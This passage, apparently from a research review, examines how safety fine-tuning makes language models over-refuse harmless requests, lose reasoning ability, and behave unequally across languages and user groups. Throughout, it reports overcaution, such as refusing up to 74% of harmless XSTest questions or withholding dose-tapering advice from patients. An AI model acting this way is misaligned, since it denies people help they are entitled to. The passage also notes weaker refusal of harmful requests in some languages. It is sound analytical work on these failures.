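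Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models much less harmful and barely changed their scores on standard tests. With 2,000 safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.09% on yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 77.16% without any. On questions about everyday physical tasks, it scored 79.33%, compared with 79.65%. But the same model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

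The counting example predicts this result for a dataset with many ordinary requests and few that resemble harmful ones. The training data had ten helpful examples for every safety example, and the model still answered general instructions, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data had too few harmless requests like those in XSTest, but they did not test this by adding some.

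Their data could be too narrow for safety as well. Models they trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models they trained on instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. A model that relies on the form of a request can therefore miss harmful requests in a different form as well as refuse harmless ones.

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, reported a wider loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a public dataset combined with conversations from their chat app, GoatChat. They then removed the answers they called "aligned", in which the assistant avoided giving the requested information, and trained a second model with the same settings.

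| Test | Llama 2 before training | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The paper's summary reports a harm of 4 to 33%, but these percentages are gains relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 4 to 25%. The largest figure comes from HumanEval and is the least certain, because that benchmark has only 164 problems. The model trained with refusals solved 15 of them and the other model solved 20. The difference on MMLU, which has 15,908 questions, is much less likely to be due to chance.

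The experiment can't show that refusals caused the losses. Removing the refusals also shrank the dataset by about a third, and Bekbayev and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a random third removed. The filter may also have removed other kinds of unhelpful answers. On HumanEval and DROP, even the model trained without refusals scored below the original Llama 2, so something else in the data or training lowered its scores. The team did not report how many wrong answers were refusals, so it is unclear whether the first model had lost ability or just declined more questions.

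### Adding harmless requests to the training data

More recent experiments compare safety datasets with and without harmless requests. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three safety datasets and tested it on XSTest. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 contain only harmful requests, while R1-ACT contains 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed pattern in which the model restates the request, decides whether it is harmful, and stops or answers accordingly. The team also trained on only ten examples from each set.

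| Safety examples | Harmless requests in the full set | Harmless XSTest questions answered, full set | Harmless XSTest questions answered, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 100% | not applicable |
| DirectRefusal | 0 of 1,000 | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 0 of 1,000 | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 100 of 959 | 81.2% | 43.8% |

DirectRefusal and STAR-1 gave almost the same result, although DirectRefusal has one sentence of reasoning per example and STAR-1 has several paragraphs. Longer reasoning about safety rules evidently did not keep the model from refusing harmless requests when every training example ended in a refusal. In these refusals, the models also repeated stock phrases from their training data, as one would expect if they had learned to give a fixed response to a surface cue.

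R1-ACT did much better, probably because it includes harmless requests. Another model wrote the answers to those requests, so the benefit did not depend on s1.1-7B writing its own examples. But R1-ACT also differs by explicitly deciding whether a request is harmful, which may have helped.

Xie and colleagues treat the ten-example version of R1-ACT as a test of composition because all ten requests were harmful, whereas the full dataset has 859 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones. The share of harmless questions answered fell by 37.4 points, from 81.2% to 43.8%, but the team had changed both the number of examples and the mix. The other two datasets contain only harmful requests at either size, so they show how much the number alone might matter. Cutting DirectRefusal to ten examples raised the share of questions answered by 2 points, while cutting STAR-1 to ten lowered it by 19. The smaller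 number of examples could therefore explain none of R1-ACT's fall or about half of it. Results from ten examples may also depend on which ten the researchers picked. Training on R1-ACT's 859 harmful examples alone would be a much better test.

R1-ACT's lower over-refusal may have come with a loss of safety. Its model was as safe as STAR-1's on three tests of harmful requests and attempts to trick it, averaging 98.4% safe responses. On BeaverTails questions, however, it gave harmful answers 40.0% of the time, compared with 17.1% for STAR-1 and 1.2% for DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal has an advantage on BeaverTails because it draws on the same collection, and some BeaverTails questions are mild enough to answer.

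*FalseReject* targets over-refusal with training data built from about 15,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories. One model wrote each request, another judged whether it was unsafe, and the first used the criticism to make the next version look more harmful while keeping it harmless. Other models also wrote the answers, which separate the safe reading of a request from any unsafe one, respond to the safe reading in detail and explain the possible risk. *FalseReject* reports that supervised fine-tuning on this data substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without compromising overall safety or general language ability. As with R1-ACT, the model being trained did not need to write the helpful answers itself.

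The most detailed evidence comes from *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They prompted the model itself to write refusals to about 40,000 manipulative requests, then trained it on those refusals using LoRA.

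After training on refusals alone, the model refused 84.75% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.47%. Its unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%. Few of those questions have anything to do with political propaganda, so individual words can't explain most of the refusals. It seems more likely that the model learned to refuse everything, a rule that also fits a dataset containing only refusals.

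This result is especially useful for separating the two data explanations. The model had written its own refusals, although under instructions to refuse, so the training text should have been fairly close to its own. It still over-refused severely, so self-generated data did not prevent the problem when the data covered only one kind of response.

The team then added pairs of requests on the same subject. For example, one might ask what role a border agency played in a refugee policy, and the other might ask for a text condemning the agency as malicious. In a test on 1,539 new pairs, adding 4,986 harmless requests of this kind to the refusals cut wrong refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered 443 more of the harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more of the harmful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm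 those 64 answers could do.

The benefit was also mostly limited to the subject that the examples covered. In a separate comparison, the team added harmless political requests to a mixture that already included general helpful examples. Wrong refusals on the political pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the model still refused 13.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, the same share as before. In a second model, made by DeepSeek, wrong refusals on the political pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer might therefore need harmless examples for every sensitive subject that users are likely to raise.

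López-Ávila and colleagues also built a broader set of 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording, and training on it sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. The set's 18 types of request include all ten types in XSTest, so this reduction is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems. The effect on safety is unclear because in the main text they report fewer unsafe responses than after training on refusals alone, but in a figure caption they describe an increase from near zero.

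Developers can also penalise wrong refusals directly. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing harmful requests, an equal penalty for refusing harmless ones, and a reward for helpful answers. Before training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters responded acceptably to 96.31% of harmless questions designed to resemble harmful ones. Training on direct refusals reduced this to 87.33%, while the new method reduced it only to 93.14% and left the model safer on most tests. The method raised the score on two models with 3 billion parameters. The comparison supports including both kinds of request, but the training procedure also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

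### Over-refusal with other causes

The source of the helpful answers made some difference to refusal rates in the political experiments. When López-Ávila and colleagues added 5,000 harmless requests with answers from SafeChain, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. When they used answers from Qwen3-8B itself to nearly the same requests, the model refused 5.2%. With another version of the refusal data, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. The lower refusal rates came with a modest loss of safety.

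That seems to support the distribution-mismatch explanation, but the comparison changed more than who wrote the answers. The team checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, but did not do the same for the SafeChain answers. For harmless requests, the team used KL divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model, rather than training it to copy either set of answers. The answers therefore mainly determined the text on which the predictions had to match. Chance may also account for part of the smaller gap, since changing only the random seed shifted XSTest refusals by up to 8 points in other runs. It is less likely to explain the larger gap of almost 21 points.

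Some over-refusal comes from the system prompt. In XSTest's 2023 results, removing Llama 2's safety prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%. Narrow training data may have made the model sensitive to certain words, and the prompt may have made it more so, but more than half of the full refusals disappeared without any new training examples.

Some wrong refusals seem to come from an overly broad rule about violence rather than from misunderstanding a word such as "kill". With the safety prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned a safe context, such as a video game. It usually identified the context but still refused. In one case, it refused to explain how to hurt someone, whether in a game or in real life. A developer may want such a rule because users often disguise harmful requests as fiction. Röttger and colleagues accept that some over-refusal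 may be worthwhile for this reason.

Training data can also teach over-refusal directly, through responses that refuse requests many people would consider harmless. In one of the safety examples used by Bianchi and colleagues, the response declines to list the worst insults. The developer would have to change that response, because adding more varied examples would still leave the model training on the refusal.

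The narrow coverage of safety examples is still the best-supported explanation for the large increases in over-refusal. These increases occur with both short and long reasoning, and with refusals written by other models or by the model itself. Adding harmless requests to the training data usually reduces over-refusal, but it does not reliably protect other abilities. Of the three models Xie and colleagues trained, the one trained on R1-ACT refused the fewest harmless questions but lost almost as much reasoning accuracy as the one trained on DirectRefusal.

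## Less informative answers, and unequal losses across languages

Safety tuning can make a model's answers less informative even when it doesn't refuse, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that answer quality has been preserved. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o explicitly refused only 0.44% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 0.06%.

Yoon and colleagues found that the size of this loss varied between languages. This variation is relevant to whether training data causes the loss, because most safety examples are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

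### Comparing answers side by side

Yoon and colleagues paired each of four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, with an unrestricted copy whose refusal mechanism was disabled. Both versions answered 300 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in each of six languages. The prompts came in equal numbers from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, and GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which version's answer was more helpful.

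The team defined the safety cost in a language *L* as the probability that the judge prefers the unrestricted copy:

$$\text{Cost}_L=P(M_{\text{unrestricted}}\succ M_{\text{safety-tuned}}\mid L)$$

In practice this is a win rate, and ties affect how to read it. Yoon and colleagues used a scoring system described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), in which a tie counts as half a win and a "significant" win counts as three. Without that extra weight, if the unrestricted copy wins *W* comparisons, ties *T* and loses *D*, the cost as a percentage is

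$$\text{Cost}=100\times\frac{W+T/2}{W+T+D}$$

Two identical models would therefore score 50, not 0. A score of 58 could come from 58 wins and 42 losses, or from 16 wins, 84 ties and no losses. A score below 50 means the judge preferred the safety-tuned model overall. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference |
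|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more from safety tuning than English speakers do. On average, only Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 clearly show this pattern. Even for those two, the judge preferred the safety-tuned version in every language, but by a smaller margin outside English.

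The unrestricted copies may have lost some of these comparisons because disabling refusals damaged them. Gemma's copy averaged 62.2 on a set of ordinary multilingual tests, compared with 66.0 for the original, and its English answers were typically about 30% shorter. Among answers of similar length, Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 13.3, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. On 300 ordinary instructions with no sensitive content, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared and Gemma's fell to 6.2 points, so most of the gap seems to depend on prompts that look sensitive.

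Small differences in win rate can easily be noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that a test with 500 prompts and one judge can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. By that standard, Gemma's gap is clear and the gaps for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are borderline. Averaging over five languages makes the Qwen results somewhat more reliable.

The judge's choices mostly matched those of people. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. Cohen's kappa between speaker and judge was 0.63 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The check did not cover Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

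### How much of the cost comes from refusals

Refusals explain most of the performance loss on OR-Bench's hard subset but little of it on the other two sets. On the hard subset, for example, the safety-tuned Gemma refused 22% of prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, and its loss rose by almost the same amount, from 24 to 54 points. On the main OR-Bench set, it refused only 1% in English and 6% in Korean, yet its loss rose from 7.5 to 33 points. On XSTest, it refused fewer prompts in Korean than in English, but its loss was 17 points larger in Korean.

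To find out what else mattered, the team took the cases where both versions complied and had GPT-4.1 sort the judge's explanations into eight kinds of reason. Usability and coverage were the most common, followed by accuracy and clear organisation. The pattern was similar across models and languages, which Yoon and colleagues interpret as evidence that safety tuning suppresses detail and precision. But the labels cover wins by both versions, and the safety-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 won more often than they lost. The labels are therefore better evidence of what the judge valued than of what safety tuning removed.

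One of their example prompts was about how to test security cameras. The safety-tuned Qwen2.5 listed ten checks, while the unrestricted copy listed fourteen, including camera movement, alarm connections and record-keeping. The judge rated the longer list slightly better. None of the missing checks is sensitive, so the difference could be ordinary variation between two answers. Detecting a real loss requires averaging over many prompts.

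The team also told the judge to prefer the answer that withheld less and to ignore whether the answer complied with any policy. The measured loss therefore includes caution that a developer intended, such as that of a model trained to help within safe limits.

### Two models that differ in 20,000 examples

Yoon and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment without disabling anything. They trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on the same 60,000 instructions and answers, balanced across the six languages. One model also received 20,000 ordinary examples in the same mix of languages, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples, following the published recipe for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data. The safety examples included harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

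The team compared the two models on 100 prompts per language from each of XSTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and FalseReject. They left out Korean because the models often produced broken Korean. The win rate of the model without safety examples was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in the other languages, ranging from 39.5 in Thai to 43.8 in Vietnamese. English was the only language in which the judge preferred that model. This reverses the pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5 but resembles the result for the released Qwen3 32B.

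Yoon and colleagues argue that caution learned from English examples often fails to activate in other languages, so people who use those languages avoid the loss in helpfulness. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the safety examples had no effect outside English, the figure there would be about 50. It was 41.6, which means the model with safety examples gave more helpful answers. One possible reason is that the English safety data contained fuller, better-written answers than the ordinary examples it replaced, and the model carried this style over to other languages.

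The two sets of 20,000 examples differ in language, subject and style as well as in whether they teach safety. A third model trained on 20,000 ordinary English examples would help separate the effects of these differences. The experiment also covers only one small model family and measures helpfulness, not protection from harmful answers.

### Less protection and fewer refusals

Other studies show more directly that, after safety training, models can refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often in some languages than in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested several open models in 60 languages, using harmful requests and harmless ones built from the same templates. One was Olmo 3.1 32B, from the family whose safety recipe Yoon and colleagues followed. It answered 0.2% of harmful requests in English but an average of 13.7% in translation. It also refused 11.7% of harmless requests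 in English, compared with an average of 4.6% across all languages. The table gives some of the more striking cases, with Llama 3.3 70B for comparison.

| Language | Olmo: harmful requests answered | Olmo: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 11.7% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| French | 2.4% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
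| Dutch | 6.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Hungarian | 21.9% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 1.5% | 14.0% | 1.2% |

Olmo's behavior is consistent with having learned caution mainly in English and carried it over to French but hardly at all to Hungarian or Bengali. Llama, however, was far more cautious in Dutch than in English. Because Meta has not published Llama's training data, outsiders can't tell whether the safety examples are responsible. The refusal rates may also be too high for both models, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless.

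Krasnodębska and colleagues tested language coverage more directly by changing the training data. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled, and used direct preference optimization to make them prefer refusals over harmful answers. They trained one 70-billion-parameter model on 2,889 pairs of answers in English, and another on 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The English-only model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of harmful requests in English, but to 9.06% in six languages with less training text, such as Slovenian and Latvian. The model trained on all 12 languages gave harmful answers to 0.77% of harmful requests in those six languages.

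The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, which may account for some of the improvement. But after training on 17,334 pairs in six widely used languages, the rate in the other six was still 5.18%, so adding examples only in widely used languages did not eliminate the difference.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, English-only training appeared to work better than the balanced set, giving 3.29% harmful answers in the six lower-resource languages compared with 5.98%. But after English-only training, the share of the model's replies in the user's own language fell from 84% to about half. An English refusal to a Slovak speaker counts as safe in the safety score, even if that person can't read it.

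Answer quality also fell unevenly across languages, even with balanced training data. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a model rate how well the 70-billion-parameter model handled short everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. After training in all 12 languages, the average rating out of 5 fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in the widely used languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the others. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 72.97 to 72.73. The ratings are rough because the team used only 50 prompts per language. Although the training data covered all 12 languages, every preferred answer in it was a refusal.

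Adding languages to safety training can also increase over-refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, supervised fine-tuning on multilingual safety data cut the share of harmful requests that Olmo 3 7B answered from 21.5% to 4.3%. It also raised wrong refusals from 2.7% to 28.4%, even though the data included harmless requests. Further preference training reduced wrong refusals only to 19.8%. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, had a much smaller increase under the same fine-tuning, from 10.3% to 13.4%.

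*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a method that improves safety in languages absent from the training data while preserving general ability. It measured that ability with multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, which would probably not show whether answers had become less informative.

### Differences by profession and dialect

Safety tuning may also affect speakers of the same language differently. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests models on medical cases in which cautious advice could itself cause harm, and presents 22 of them twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned the patient of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule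 for reducing the dose. It gave the doctor a schedule and warned that ten days was too short.

All five models that Gringras could compare left out more when answering patients than when answering doctors. The difference averaged 0.38 points on a four-point scale of harm from omission when Claude Opus graded the answers, and 0.22 when an independent model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded them. Answers to patients included 13.1 percentage points fewer of the important steps that conflicted with usual safety advice, but did not differ significantly on other steps. That pattern suggests caution more than a lack of medical knowledge.

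Common grading methods may overlook such omissions. Of 551 answers that Claude Opus marked as harmful by omission, Gemini rated 477 as causing no harm by omission. The disagreement also affects the alprazolam example, because Gemini found a difference of only 0.06 points between Claude Opus's answers to patients and doctors across all cases. Gringras had no versions of the models without safety tuning, and the patient and doctor prompts differed in wording and clinical detail as well as profession. Some of the difference may also be reasonable, since a doctor can supervise a treatment that would be dangerous for a patient to try alone.

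A professional context can make models less forthcoming. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt set a criminal-law context. It cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where stating that the work was authorised increased refusals.

Explicit mentions of identity can have the same effect. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Llama 3 refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when users wrote in dialect without stating an identity. Dialect speakers received less sanitised answers than users of standard American English and were more exposed to hostile content. As with Olmo in Hungarian and Bengali, unfamiliar wording seems to have weakened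 both the models' protections and their caution.

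## Reasoning loss and examples written by other models

Adding harmless requests does little to protect reasoning, as the results for R1-ACT showed. According to the distribution-mismatch explanation, models lose reasoning ability because another model wrote their safety examples. Experiments partly support this. Models usually keep more of their reasoning when they write or rewrite their own safety examples, but the benefit ranges from about 30 percentage points to none. The largest gains come from comparisons that changed other things besides who wrote the examples.

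The explanation relies on the hypothesis that the large weight changes needed to learn unfamiliar wording also disrupt unrelated abilities. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, proposes that learning likely tokens requires very little change in the weights, while learning unlikely ones pushes the weights in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour.

### Measuring the distance between examples and model

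KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution *q* lies from another, *p*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

KL(*q*‖*p*) is the average, over responses *y* drawn from *q*, of the logarithm of how much more likely *y* is under *q* than under *p*. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *q* sometimes produces a response that *p* never would. KL(*q*‖*p*) usually differs from KL(*p*‖*q*).

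The loss in supervised fine-tuning is a cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) over the training examples. If the examples come from a distribution *q*, then −log *p*<sub>θ</sub> equals −log *q* plus log(*q*/*p*<sub>θ</sub>), and averaging over *q* gives

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}=\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy of }q}+\underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

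Entropy measures how varied the examples are and doesn't depend on the model's weights, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which moves the model towards whatever wrote the examples. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then picks up the writer's style of reasoning and threshold for refusing as well as the writer's safe behaviour.

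A hypothetical example shows why it might matter which model writes the training examples. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request by complying, refusing in its usual wording, or refusing in different wording. It complies half the time, and when it refuses, it nearly always uses its usual wording. One training set contains the refusals this model would write, in the same proportions, and another contains a different model's refusals.

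| Response | Model before training | Its own refusals | The other model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal in the model's usual wording | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Refusal in the other model's wording | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from the model before training | 0 | 0.69 | 2.45 |

Learning from its own refusals, the model drops the harmful answer and doubles the probability of each refusal, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For the other model's refusals it is

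$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.45}+0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx 2.45$$

Training on either set of refusals would make the model perfectly safe on this request, but the other model's refusals require it to change about three and a half times as much.

### Why the model's own safe answers are the closest target

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, proved that the same holds in general. Let *p* be the model before safety tuning and α the probability that its response passes a safety filter. Let *p*⁺ be the model's own distribution after removing everything that fails and scaling up the rest, so that *p*⁺(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/α. For any distribution *r* that contains only passing responses,

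$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The proof replaces *p* with α*p*⁺ in the definition of KL divergence and separates out log α. The term −log α is the unavoidable divergence from becoming safe. The remaining term is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺, so the model's own filtered answers are the closest safe target. In the example, α is 0.5, so −log α is 0.69, and the other model's wording adds 1.76.

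The proof assumes a finite set of possible responses, a fixed filter that either passes or fails each one, and a model that gives every passing response nonzero probability. "Safe" means only that the filter passes a response, so the target includes any mistakes the filter makes.

A more practical difficulty is that a model that usually complies produces few safe answers to collect. Lee and colleagues therefore instruct the model to refuse while it writes the examples, which changes the kind of refusals it writes. If a share λ of the requests is harmful, the other model's examples are further away than the self-written ones by

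$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,(G_h-H)$$

*G*<sub>b</sub> and *G*<sub>h</sub> are the extra divergence of the other model's answers on harmless and harmful requests, and *H* is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. If the instruction makes the model write very unusual refusals, *H* can be large enough to make the expression negative, in which case the other model's examples are closer. Lee and colleagues derive an upper limit on *H*, but the advantage of self-written examples still depends on all three quantities.

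Even a close target doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its abilities. Lee and colleagues also limit how much the average score on harmless requests can change:

$$|\Delta\,\text{score}|\le \mathbb{E}[1-\alpha]+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]}$$

Here δ is the divergence that remains between the target and the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, the filter rejected 0.74% of the model's answers to harmless requests. If δ averaged only 0.02, the score could still change by about 11 points under the formula. The formula also covers only requests like those in the training set, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to others. Competition mathematics is very different from SafeChain's requests, so experiments are needed to test whether closer examples protect performance on it.

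### Having the model rewrite the examples

Training a model on text it has produced is a form of self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the term as training in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an influential early version. It aimed to stop training on ordinary tasks from eroding a model's general abilities and existing safety, which is almost the opposite of safety tuning's purpose. The method shows the model each request with a reference answer and asks it to write its own response using the reference as a guide.

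In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues applied this idea to safety examples. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite the reasoning and the answer from each example separately, in its own words. They kept the original text whenever a rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or contained phrases such as "let me rewrite", which suggested that the model was discussing the task. They then fully fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones.

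Each accuracy figure below is an average over four tests: GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge). Before safety tuning, the model's average accuracy was 57.8%, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful requests were safe.

| Safety examples | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Share of the loss recovered | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
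|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting clearly helped with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. A test with s1.1-32B gave a similar result on a slightly different set of benchmarks. DirectRefusal reduced average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version reduced it to 60.1%. The share of safe responses fell from 97.0% with the original text to 93.9% with the rewritten text.

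Every rewritten set still caused some loss, and rewriting STAR-1 reduced its loss by only 3.4 points. One reason may be that STAR-1's long reasoning was already closer to what s1.1-7B writes, as its smaller initial loss suggests. But the model lost 13.7 points with the rewritten STAR-1, more than the 9.1 it lost with the rewritten DirectRefusal. Either something else causes much of the loss from STAR-1, or the rewriting didn't bring its text any closer to the model's own.

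A published example suggests that the rewriting may have failed. The original reasoning about a request concerning breaking into a safe is hesitant and conversational. The rewritten version is a compact summary with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which come from the rewriting prompt. The model also didn't see the user's request while rewriting, so its text reflects how it summarises someone else's reasoning, which may be quite different from how it would reason about the request itself.

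### Varying the number of examples and the share rewritten

Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments with DirectRefusal. In one, they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the other, they kept the number at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. They also found that tuned models whose solutions to MATH500 problems were more similar to those of the original s1.1-7B were more accurate.

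Both experiments include a condition with 600 original examples and none rewritten, but accuracy in that condition was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other. The scores appear to come from MATH500. If so, the gap is almost five standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The team may have drawn a different 600 examples, or accuracy may vary this much between repeated training runs.

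This discrepancy gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to be meaningful. The rise to 66.4% is three to four times as large, so rewriting almost certainly helped with DirectRefusal. STAR-1's 3.4-point improvement is much less certain. Even changing "This is" to "Below is" in the rewriting prompt reduced DirectRefusal's average by 2.2 points and its MATH500 score by 7.4.

The link between similarity and accuracy is weak evidence for the mismatch explanation, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will also stop writing its old solution, whatever caused the damage. Increasing the number of examples also increased the amount of training. A better test would measure how unlikely the examples are under the original model and check whether that predicts the drop in accuracy.

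### What else rewriting changes

Rewriting also makes the examples more varied, which could account for much of the gain. All 1,000 DirectRefusal examples contain the same thought, so any rewriting that varies the wording removes that repetition. In one published example, the rewritten thought is "For safety, I must not answer this question."

The content of the answers changed too. The original response in that example declines to help someone sell marijuana online and briefly recommends legal products. The rewritten one goes on to suggest selling e-books, courses or software. The narrow-data explanation would also predict an improvement from more varied wording and more helpful answers.

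R1-ACT has an even more obvious fault. The reasoning in each of its 859 harmful examples ends with a fixed statement that no further consideration is necessary, followed by a blank answer. A model trained on these examples might also stop reasoning early on a mathematics problem and leave the answer blank. In the published example, rewriting replaced the fixed statement but left the answer blank.

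Xie and colleagues did not report a control in which a different model rewrote the examples with the same prompts. If s1.1-7B kept just as much accuracy after training on those rewrites, the examples' variety and content would explain the gain better than which model wrote them.

Unfinished answers may also account for some of the measured loss. Xie and colleagues allowed each model only 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768.

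Many responses on MMLU-Pro probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. On 12,032 questions, the model scored 4.3% after training on the original R1-ACT and 7.6% after training on the rewritten STAR-1, which is too far below guessing to be chance. Even before safety tuning, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7%, compared with 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning in these tests may therefore be a problem of length or format, which rewriting could partly repair.

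### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses no text from another model. It takes the requests from SafeChain and adds an instruction before each harmful one, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. The model answers harmless requests as usual. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, removes unsafe answers. Training then pairs the remaining answers with the original requests, leaving out the instruction, so that the model learns to refuse without being told to. Using a different classifier gave very similar results.

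*RealSafe-R1* had taken a similar approach in 2025, using 15,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under instructions to refuse. It reports that the tuned models kept their reasoning ability because the examples stayed within the original distribution. But the tuned models were R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so the examples came from a closely related model.

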